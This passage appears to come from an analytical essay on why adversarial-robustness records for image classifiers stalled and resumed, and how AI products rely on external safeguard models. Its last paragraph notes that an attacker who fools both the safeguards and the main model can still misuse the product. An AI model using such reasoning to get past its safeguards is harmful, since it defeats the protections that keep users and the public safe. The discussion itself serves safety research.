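The timing is evidence against a loss of interest as the explanation for the missed forecast of 2022. The CIFAR-10 record stopped rising in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, while researchers were still publishing many new defences. Carlini calls the robustness of image classifiers the most studied problem in the field. Progress also resumed in early 2023, when language models were already attracting enormous attention. The lack of a better image generator therefore explains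 the stall more convincingly than a loss of interest.

Lost interest explains the lack of new RobustBench entries since 2024 better than difficulty does, so the lack of entries is weak evidence that the problem is hard. The scaling experiments are stronger evidence, since they predicted small gains from extra compute while record robust accuracy was still rising.

Researchers who moved to language models still faced the problem of worst-case attacks. According to *AI in 2025*, the practical improvements came from external safeguards, which are additional models placed around the main one. These can make a product harder to misuse even if the main model is as easy to fool as before, so a test of the main model alone would miss the improvement. But safeguards are machine-learning models too, and an attacker who can fool both them and the main model can still misuse the product.
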